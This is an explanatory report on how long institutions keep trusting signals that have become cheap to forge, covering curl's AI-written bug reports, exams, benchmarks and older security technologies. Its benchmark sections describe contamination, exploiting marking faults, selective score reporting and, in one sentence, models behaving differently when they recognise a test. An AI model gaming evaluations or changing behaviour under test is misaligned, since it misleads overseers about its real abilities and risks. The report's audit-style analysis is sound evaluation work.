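Curl is open-source software, so anyone can read its code, propose a change (a patch) or report a flaw. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, often know nothing about a contributor, but they used to learn something from the work itself. A tidy patch changed the right part of the program, followed the project's conventions and explained why the change was needed, which was hard to do without understanding the surrounding code. A bug report that named the faulty function and gave steps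 for triggering the fault had probably come from someone who had spent hours finding it.

Mistakes at curl could affect many people because the software has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, according to Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it (*The pressure*, 2026). From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) gives the rates as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

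In May 2025, the curl project received a report of an attack through HTTP/3, a protocol for sending web pages. The report included sample attack code, details of the test set-up and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. But the function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told an audience in early 2026 that he had wasted "far too much time" on the report.

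Before 2025, somewhat more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, so maintainers had to read at least 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, instead of six or seven. In his slides, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 percent of submissions were AI-written junk, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. He suspected that AI had also misled many people whose reports did not look AI-written.

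The false reports sent to curl wasted time, because the maintainers investigated a detailed report for longer before giving up. Curl lost no bounty money to these reports, since it paid only for flaws it had confirmed.

### The remedies curl tried

Curl's maintainers first asked people who submitted reports to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, but then people stopped admitting they had. Disclosure rules for job applicants could fail in the same way. The maintainers also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them in public, which helped a little.

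On 31 January 2026, curl ended the bounty. Under Frankel and Kartik's model, this should have reduced the junk, but it is hard to tell whether it did, because curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a site that runs bounty schemes, to the code-hosting site GitHub. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Later that month he wrote that the flow had fallen substantially, but wondered whether people hadn't found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards, because GitHub lacked features it needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports.

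Bounty payments were probably not the only cause of the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, while curl's reports rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid for reports said its reports had increased by 600 percent.

Another suggestion was to charge people for reporting. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee, with a $20 reward for a report that proved real. A reporter would then expect to profit only if they were more than 50 percent sure of being right. The fee would deter people who knew they were sending junk, but it would do much less to deter those who trusted a chatbot's false claim, because they would feel sure too. It might also discourage a careful researcher who had found something odd but wasn't certain it was dangerous. Stenberg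 rejected fees for practical reasons, including the trouble of handling international payments and refunds and the risk of excluding people with legitimate reports.

Curl could also judge the reporter instead of the report. Stenberg wants to be able to set conditions such as a minimum account age or a limit on how often someone can report, and he expects that curl will eventually need to use reporters' records with other projects. Vouching is stricter: a project accepts a newcomer's work only after a trusted contributor has put their reputation behind that person. As with Kessler's recommendation letters, the signal is the willingness to vouch, which a chatbot can't supply. But a stranger who has found a serious flaw may not know anyone on the project. Refusing all outside patches would shut out even strangers who could find someone to vouch for them.

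Requiring a test that maintainers can run themselves avoids most of this problem. The false HTTP/3 report contained debugger output, which is easy to invent because it is only text. A small program that crashes curl on a maintainer's own computer is direct evidence of a fault, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Maintainers would still have to run strangers' code in isolation and work out whether the crash was a security problem or an ordinary bug.

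### When the AI-written reports became good

By late April 2026, junk security reports were no longer a problem at curl. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report involved AI to some degree, yet 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024. Many more of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs.

Better tools are a more likely explanation for the improved reports than the end of curl's bounty. When Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they had seen the same trend, people from more than 25 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Ending curl's bounty can't have improved the reports those projects received. The poll was informal, and developers who had noticed the trend were more likely to answer, but it's unlikely that reports to so many projects improved for separate reasons.

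The recovery did not reduce the maintainers' work. By May, reports were arriving at double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg. The table's figures are approximate because they use the midpoint of that range and apply April's share of real vulnerabilities to May's volume.

| Period | Reports, for every 100 in 2024 | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
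| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | 11 at most | 214 or more |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 70 | 380 |

Curl was receiving more reports that weren't vulnerabilities than it had when junk reports were at their peak. Many of these were still useful because they identified real bugs, but somebody had to read them all. Stenberg was spending almost all of his days on security reports, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by May he expected at least 60. None of the curl vulnerabilities found in the last few years was rated above medium severity.

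If curl had refused everything that involved AI, it would have lost nearly all of these findings, and attackers could still have used the same tools to look for the same flaws. Its maintainers had also used AI tools themselves to find more than 100 bugs that compilers, other automated tests and human audits had missed. The tools detected, for example, when a comment no longer matched what the code did. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg thinks a knowledgeable person still has to decide which findings are real and important.

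A project can run such tools before outsiders do. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, wrote in a comment on Stenberg's post that the project was finding problems before researchers and attackers did, and that fixing them early should save time later.

AI-written patches may differ from reports, because a project has to maintain any code it accepts. In February 2026, Stenberg said the fixes AI proposed were never good, even when the bug was real. He said this before he noticed that reports had improved, and he may have a better opinion of newer tools. Curl had not yet received many junk patches when it ended the bounty, though Stenberg had heard of projects that had.

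Distrust can also last too long. In early 2026, Stenberg listed the signs of an AI-written report, including excessive politeness, perfect English and too many bullet points. In 2025, those signs would have helped a maintainer decide what to skip. By April 2026, AI had also helped to write almost all the good reports, so a maintainer who still rejected anything that sounded like a chatbot would have missed real vulnerabilities. A detailed report was again reasonable evidence of a flaw, but it no longer showed that the sender understood the program. The sender's understanding now mattered less to a project that mainly wanted to find its flaws, except when the maintainers had questions. Stenberg complained that asking the sender of a junk report for details had meant talking to a chatbot through an intermediary.

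### Who felt the cost and who could change the rule

At curl, the maintainers who read false reports lost their own time on them, and they usually identified them by checking the code. They could also change the rules themselves. Even so, the bounty lasted 13 to 19 months after the decline that Stenberg dates to the second half of 2024. The maintainers had reasons to wait, since the scheme had attracted skilled researchers and they could try milder remedies first. Their choice of GitHub was easy to reverse and lasted only a month.

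ACCA gets much weaker feedback. A student who cheats successfully looks like any other student who has passed, and the losses fall later on employers, clients and honest students. ACCA didn't need to measure those losses to see a threat to its qualification, which is worth little if employers stop trusting it. It also had the authority to act, and most of its students were already taking exams in person. An organisation that had moved all its exams online would have needed to find far more exam-centre seats.

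The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) had stopped supervising exams for all candidates, so restoring supervision was a bigger job. The pressure to do so came partly from the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees actuaries by voluntary agreement and so had to rely largely on persuasion. Supervised exams returned about 28 months after ChatGPT's release.

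## Benchmark audits: when a high score stops showing ability

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks for testing AI models, with a method of marking the results. Developers publish their models' scores to show what the models can do. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. Programmers have already fixed all 500, so a score of 80 percent matters only as a signal that the model could fix a similar share of problems it has never seen.

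Forging a benchmark score means raising it without improving the wider ability it is meant to measure. This can happen if the training data included the test questions, which researchers call *contamination*. Contamination can be accidental, since the huge amounts of public text and code used for training may include test questions. A score can also rise because the model exploits faults in the marking, or because a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result, or tunes the software around the model to suit the test.

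A benchmark can also stop being useful because models really can do nearly all of it. This is called *saturation*. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now score exactly 98.5 percent. Those scores are still good evidence that the models can solve such puzzles, but they can't show which model is best. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the same ten entries range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent.

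### A coding test that came to reward memory

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a new version of a coding benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and kept 500 that seemed fair. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

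Automated tests mark the model's fix. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't given the tests, and its fix must pass all of them.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One problem was to make a diagram tool read an extra kind of label in Python code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix without that function would fail.

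In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single mathematical error, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model struggled with, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4 percent. But even if the audit found every faulty problem, those 82 would be 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed only these problems would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

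These faults cause correct answers to be rejected, so on their own they make models look worse than they are. Tests can also accept wrong answers. If a test tries a function on only three inputs, code that just returns the three expected answers will pass. OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding faults like this because it looked at problems the model tended to fail, not ones it passed too easily.

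When a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't state, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. The 31 problems make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well rather than from memory.

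To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much information their answers contained that wasn't in the prompts. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it also published evidence of contamination in its own model.

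The audit showed that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this had raised their scores. A model may have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

### Measuring contamination with fresh questions

To measure how much contamination raised a model's score, a tester can write new questions of the same kind after the model's training has ended and see how far the score drops. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder, so the tester needs to compare the drop with that of a reference that wasn't exposed to either set, such as a model trained before the old questions came out.

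| | 500 old questions | 200 fresh questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Reference model | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The reference model's 5-point drop suggests that the fresh questions are a little harder. The new model dropped by 15 points more, so contamination probably added about 15 points to its old score. Cui and colleagues used the same subtraction to study the letter-writing button, and it depends on a similar assumption here, that harder questions would lower both models' scores by the same amount. That is more plausible if the reference model is about as good as the new one. The estimate is also subject to chance, and with this many questions the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points.

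The example also shows why finding leaked questions isn't enough. Without contamination, the new model would have scored about 65 percent on the old questions. If it always gets a question right when it has seen it, the share of questions it has seen, x, satisfies

x + 0.65(1 − x) = 0.80

which gives x = 43 percent. The model had seen nearly half the test but gained only 15 points, because it could have answered most of those questions anyway. A weaker model that would have scored 20 percent would gain 34 points from seeing the same share.

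Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it may only detect whether a model has memorised the wording. On a coding benchmark, a model could still identify the project from its code and reproduce a memorised fix.

Some benchmarks keep a set of questions hidden from the start. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the organisers report top scores only on hidden sets, to reduce the risk of contamination. Some risk remains, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. Comparing public and hidden scores also isn't a proper retest, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in ARC-AGI-3, the newest of these benchmarks, and 7.8 percent on hidden ones, but the public games might have been easier for it. Scores are relative to how people did on the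 same games. This removes some differences in difficulty, but games that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, at least until it had built better tests. When it questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination there too, but this was rarer and less severe, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

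### Publishing the best of many versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, type any question they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New questions arrive every day, so a model can't simply memorise the answers. The site turns votes into scores with a formula that takes account of each opponent's strength. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B, ignoring ties, is

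1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. In a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

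Choosing the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 versions all had a true score of 1,300, but luck in the voting gave the measured scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 would average about 1,320. By the formula, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 percent of contests, which suggests only a small difference in quality, but it could still move a model past several close rivals.

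In reality the versions would differ, so some of the advantage from choosing the best would be a real gain in quality. Further voting after release would gradually remove the part due to luck, but not the advantage of a version that happened to suit the tastes of the site's voters. Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the public leaderboard wasn't necessarily the one customers could use.

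Developers with more models in more contests also received more of the site's questions and votes, which they could use in training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7 percent between them. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Training on the data therefore improves results on questions like Arena's, but scores on unrelated tasks would be a better guide to whether it makes a model better in general.

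Singh and colleagues disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the site and noticed that one was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals' models. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

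ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. To score 100 percent, a model must complete every level in no more moves than the median person who completed it. Many people don't reach that standard, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51 percent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in May. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent.

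However, the 100 percent score came from a special setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the harness can make so much difference. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent,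 and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everyone, without developer-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since begun reporting both kinds of score. The table combines its figures with Faisal's. The 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list and presumably refers to the adapted setup.

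| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing scores from the same setup shows how much of the progress came from the models. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 points in the standard setup. With OpenAI's preferred settings it rose by 62 points, although the earlier score comes from the public games. Either way, the models had become far better at these games. Comparing July's 7.8 percent with September's 99.9 percent would give a rise of 92 points, but that counts the change of setup as a gain in ability.

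GPT-6 Astra's results were also on hidden games, so memorization is unlikely to explain them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It still stands by its cautious claim at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model could learn anything a person can, since the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

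Both setups are reasonable. The adapted score is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model through ChatGPT, where the two settings are on. The standard setup shows how models compare when they get the same help, but it penalises models that depend on the reasoning it discards. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning it did before each move, compared with 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the adapted setup.

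A harness comes closer to forging a score when it supplies some of the ability the test is supposed to measure. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent with this harness on the public games. The model still had to work out each game's rules, but its general strategy came from the researchers, who could study the public games while designing the harness. They also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game on which the model scored below 80, and kept the better score. Zeng and colleagues disclose all this and note that ARC Prize hadn't verified the results. Only a test on hidden games would show how much of that score carries over to them.

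### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

Developers and buyers might only need to know which model is better, and a flawed benchmark can still show this if the flaw affects every model in the same way. In the contamination example, seeing 43 percent of the questions raised one model's score from the 65 percent it deserved to 80 percent, and another's from 20 percent to 54 percent. The gap shrank from 45 points to 26, but the better model stayed ahead.

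Flaws often affect some models more than others, though. If only the weaker of two models had seen the questions, its score could rise from 55 percent to 74 and pass the stronger model's 65. The advantage on Chatbot Arena was uneven because some developers could test many private versions while others didn't know that was allowed. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup but came second in the adapted setup. A buyer who didn't know which setup a score came from could easily pick the wrong model for the job.

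A large gap in scores on a flawed benchmark probably still reflects a difference in ability, but a gap of a few points may not. A model that scores 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified is probably better at coding than one that scores 40. Scores of 79 and 81 are a much weaker basis for choosing between two models, because 31 almost impossible problems are worth 6 points.

Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, its scores can exaggerate progress. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text, which may contain more discussion of the benchmark and its answers. They could be better than older models, but by less than the scores suggest.

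Judging whether a model is dangerous also requires knowing how much it can do, not just how it ranks against rivals. When it launched SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its safety framework. Tests that reject correct fixes could understate that ability and make a model look safer than it is, while contamination could overstate it. These errors might partly cancel out, but nobody could rely on that. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test would add a third source of error.

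### When people stopped citing the scores

Scores on SWE-bench Verified were easy to forge from the day it came out, in the sense that its answers were already public and models could pick them up in ordinary training. Counting from that day, OpenAI's trust lag was 18 months. But OpenAI says the benchmark was a strong signal at first, and the scores probably became less reliable as models ran out of problems they could solve fairly. The lag was zero if counted from the publication of OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI announced the flaws and its decision to stop reporting scores on the same day.

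Others have been slower to drop the benchmark, or have chosen to label it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, still lists it on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but marks it "Flawed". That may be a sensible compromise if readers notice the label, since the old scores remain useful for large comparisons.

OpenAI seems to have kept to its decision. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) names nine benchmarks in the graphs from GPT-6.2's November 2026 launch, and SWE-bench Verified isn't one of them. He also says companies select such graphs to make their models look good. A developer that picks its best nine benchmarks has the same kind of advantage as one that picks the best of 27 versions, so leaving a benchmark out of a launch doesn't show that the developer has stopped trusting it.

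The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 adjusted in five weeks by publishing a second score, which helps only if people who quote the first score also mention it. OpenAI published its complaint about the harness on 29 July, and ARC Prize released both scores for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day the model came out. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless opened with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the other score, 62.7 percent.

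The problems with Chatbot Arena's scores were demonstrated on a clear date, but there is no clear date when people stopped relying on the scores. Cohere raised its concerns with the organisers in November 2024, and the next month they published a policy in which they promised to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues kept seeing differences in those rates and released their audit in April 2025. After that, each reader had to decide how much to discount the scores.

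Buyers and regulators rarely publish how much weight they give a benchmark, so it is harder to tell when they stop relying on one than when developers do. Researchers could count the public tenders and safety rules that still cited SWE-bench Verified scores after February 2026 without mentioning the audit.

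## Comparing the dated cases: how long lags last and what shortens them

In the ten AI cases with usable dates, the median trust lag is a little over two years. The shortest lasted less than a month, and the longest has passed 44 months and is still running. Lags were mostly longer for security technologies that criminals or researchers learned to forge before generative AI. The evidence is strongest that enforceable deadlines and changes in who pays for fraud end reliance, though employers on Freelancer.com moved fastest, with neither.

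### The AI cases

Lags in the table run from the cheap date. For written work, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 serves as the demonstration date.

| Signal | Demonstration | Cheap date | Withdrawal | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters, Freelancer.com | Nov 2022 | Apr 2023 | May 2023 (weight halved) | under 1 |
| Complex prose, machine learning papers | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | late 2023 | about 12 |
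| Detailed bug reports, curl | unclear | second half of 2024 | Jan 2026 (payments ended) | 13–19 |
| SWE-bench Verified scores, OpenAI | Feb 2026 | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 | 18 |
| Essay ratings, Duke admissions | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | 2024 or earlier | 25 at most |
| Unsupervised exams, actuaries (IFoA) | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Apr 2025 | 28 |
| Remote exams, accountants (ACCA) | Nov 2022 | autumn 2023 | Mar 2026 | 29 |
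| Unsupervised exams, Princeton | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 or later | July 2026 | 43 at most |
| Grades based on homework, Texas | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | still issued, fall 2025 | 36 or more |
| Voiceprints, Centrelink | early 2023 | early 2023 | still in use, Nov 2026 | 44 or more |
| Picture CAPTCHAs | 2016 | 2024–2026 | still in use | under 36 so far |
| Attention checks, online surveys | Nov 2025 | unclear | still in use, 2026 | unknown |

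These lags don't all end with the same kind of event. Employers on Freelancer.com halved the weight they gave a letter but kept reading letters. ACCA closed most of its remote exams. Curl stopped paying for bug reports but still investigates every one. If we measured the Freelancer.com lag until employers ignored letters altogether, it would be at least 15 months and would no longer stand out.

The start date is equally a matter of choice. Counting from ChatGPT's release would add 10 months to ACCA's lag, and counting from OpenAI's audit would reduce OpenAI's lag to zero.

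### Unfinished lags and famous cases

Suppose ten institutions trust a signal on the day it becomes cheap to forge. One drops it after 6 months, another after 12, and so on up to 60, for an average lag of 33 months. A researcher who looks three years after that day will find an average of only 21 months among the six that have dropped it, because the four slowest still trust the signal and aren't counted.

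The same thing happens with the real cases. CAPTCHAs and attention checks have start dates too uncertain to use, which leaves ten cases. The eight finished lags average about 22 months, using the middle of the range for curl and the highest possible figure for Duke and Princeton. Including the two unfinished lags, Texas and Centrelink, at their present lengths raises the average to 25 months, which is a minimum. If both lasted another three years, the average would be 32 months.

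The median is more stable. It is about 22 months for the eight finished lags and 27 for all ten. The median for all ten will stay at 27 however long the Texas and Centrelink lags last, because both are already longer than that.

These cases are also not a random sample. Journalists wrote about Centrelink because a cloned voice got in, and about ACCA because the change affected students all over the world. News coverage misses companies that quietly stopped asking for cover letters in January 2023, which makes lags look too long. It also misses licensing boards that still haven't noticed a problem, which makes lags look too short. A researcher could avoid both errors by surveying a complete list, such as every body that licenses a profession in one country, about when each changed its exams.

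### Three signals that failed before generative AI

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Even a small change to the file produces a very different string, so a matching string has served as a signal that nobody has altered the file. A forger has to make a *collision*, a pair of different files with the same string. A person who digitally signs the harmless file in the pair unknowingly signs the other one too.

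Researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005. The next year NIST urged a rapid move to SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions it had already specified. But for another decade websites kept using SHA-1 in their certificates, the files that prove a site's identity to a browser.

Microsoft's deadline seems to have ended certificate issuers' reliance on SHA-1. In November 2013, the company announced that it would refuse SHA-1 certificates after 2016, according to The Hacker News (2017). Issuers stopped using SHA-1 on 1 January 2017, SecurityWeek reports. Less than eight weeks later, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) showed that the attack worked in practice.

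Google planned to publish the code 90 days later, which would let anyone make a colliding pair of PDF files under certain conditions. If forgery became easy in May 2017, certificate issuers had a negative lag of about five months. But CWI (2017), the Dutch institute that made the collision with Google, wrote at the top of its press release that "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". SHA-1 was still in wide use elsewhere, and the industry had known about its weakness for 12 years.

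The US government is giving itself much longer to end its remaining uses of SHA-1. In December 2022, NIST announced that after 31 December 2030 the government won't buy encryption modules that still use it. As NIST points out, this gave companies eight years' notice. Some of the remaining reliance may be reasonable. A 2015 policy, which NIST (2022) lists among its earlier advice, told agencies to stop making new signatures with SHA-1 but let them keep checking old ones.

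Text-message login codes have stayed in use even longer after a warning that they would soon be disallowed. Entering the code is supposed to show that the person logging in has the customer's phone. But criminals can intercept the message, get a phone company to move the number to their own SIM card, or trick the customer into reading out the code. In a 2016 draft, NIST deprecated the codes and warned that they "will no longer be allowed in future releases" (quoted in Schneier 2016, *NIST is No Longer Recommending Two-Factor Authentication Using SMS*).

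NIST explained its reasons in a post that Data Privacy and Security Insider (2016) dates to 29 July. It wrote that researchers were intercepting messages in bulk with less and less time and effort, and that some "phone numbers" were really internet accounts protected only by a password.

Nine years later, NIST's July 2025 edition still allowed the codes. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes them as "restricted", the only method with that status. An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users of the risks and plan for when NIST stops accepting them.

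Institutions that have dropped text codes have usually done so under pressure from a regulator or supplier. In July 2024, Singapore's major retail banks agreed to stop using one-time passwords for some logins within three months, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (2024). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) began a phase-out in July 2025, and Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of March 2026. Microsoft will end text codes for its Entra ID work accounts on 1 February 2027 but has set no date for ordinary customers. It blames AI for making phishing more effective, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is killing off SMS authentication codes* (2026). In November 2026, the Bank of Israel was still only requiring banks and card companies to consider alternatives, according to NEWSru.co.il's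 *Банк Израиля требует от кредитных компаний изменить механизмы подтверждения сделок* (2026).

The magnetic stripe on a payment card is meant to show that the customer has the real card. But the data on it never change, so a thief who copies them with a device hidden in a card reader can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for every payment, so a copied code won't work for another payment.

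American shops began accepting chip cards in large numbers when card networks changed who paid for fraud. From 1 October 2015, merchants faced the losses from counterfeit cards used in their shops, PYMNTS reports. The number of locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.7 million, or 80 percent of storefronts, in June 2019, according to Visa (2019).

Cards will keep the magnetic stripe for years. According to Hyman (2026), in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes*, no Mastercard credit or debit card will have one by 2033. But chips already handled 97.8 percent of face-to-face card payments worldwide by the end of 2025, so the stripe on most bank cards is now a leftover and its removal date is a poor measure of trust.

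By contrast, most of the cards that deliver food benefits in the United States under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, have no chip. In October 2026, the Department of Agriculture proposed requiring every state to add chips. Fewer than a third of states had switched or begun to, according to NPR's *Trump administration pushes for food assistance card upgrade to fight fraud* (2026).

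There is no good date for when text codes or magnetic stripes became cheap to forge. The table measures the lag for text codes from NIST's warning in July 2016 and the lag for stripes from the change in liability in October 2015, since counterfeiting must have been common by then. The true lags are probably longer.

| Signal and user | Count starts | Reliance ended | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
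| SHA-1, website certificates | May 2017 | Jan 2017 | −5 |
| SHA-1, last US government uses | May 2017 | Dec 2030 (planned) | 163 |
| Text codes, some Singapore bank customers | July 2016 | Oct 2024 | 98 |
| Text codes, UAE banks | July 2016 | Mar 2026 (deadline) | 116 |
| Text codes, Microsoft work accounts | July 2016 | Feb 2027 (planned) | 126 |
| Text codes, US government standard | July 2016 | still allowed | 124 or more |
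| Stripes on bank cards, US shops | Oct 2015 | June 2019 (80% take chips) | 44 |
| Stripes on US food-benefit cards | Oct 2015 | still in use | 132 or more |

The older lags look far longer than the AI ones partly because they have had more time to grow. A lag that began with ChatGPT's release can't yet be longer than 48 months, so it is fairer to compare how many lags ended within that time. Eight of the ten AI lags did, compared with two of the eight older ones.

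Even this doesn't show that institutions have become quicker. Half of the older rows are about text codes, so those rows aren't independent of each other. Replacing card readers in millions of shops takes longer than telling admissions staff to stop scoring essays. These three technologies are well documented largely because they took so long to disappear.

### Who pays for the fraud

The two tables contain 20 rows, and the possible causes of a short lag tend to occur together, so no statistical method could reliably separate their effects. The most useful evidence comes from comparing different users of the same signal.

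American bank cards and food-benefit cards had the same magnetic stripes, which thieves could copy. From 2015, merchants had to pay for counterfeit bank cards, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2024) notes that federal law protects people whose debit cards are copied. People on food benefits now mostly bear the loss. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that federal funds can't replace benefits stolen on or after 21 December 2024.

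*Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients* (Hager, 2026) reports that thieves took $470 million from more than 990,000 households in 2025, or about $475 each. Four-fifths of American storefronts began accepting chip cards within four years of the liability shift, while most benefit cards still lacked chips after 11 years. This comparison is the best support for the idea that moving the losses shortens a lag.

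Other differences could have contributed. Card networks can write new terms for merchants, whereas the Department of Agriculture has to draft a rule, consult on it and get White House approval. Congress also hasn't paid for the new cards.

Even after nearly four years of liability for the losses, one storefront in five still didn't take chips in June 2019. Some owners may have expected fraud to cost them less than a new terminal. Counterfeit fraud probably moved to the shops that didn't take chips. It fell by 87 percent at merchants who had upgraded but by only 62 percent overall. If the upgraded merchants had accounted for 80 percent of this fraud in 2015, fraud at the rest must have risen by almost 40 percent.

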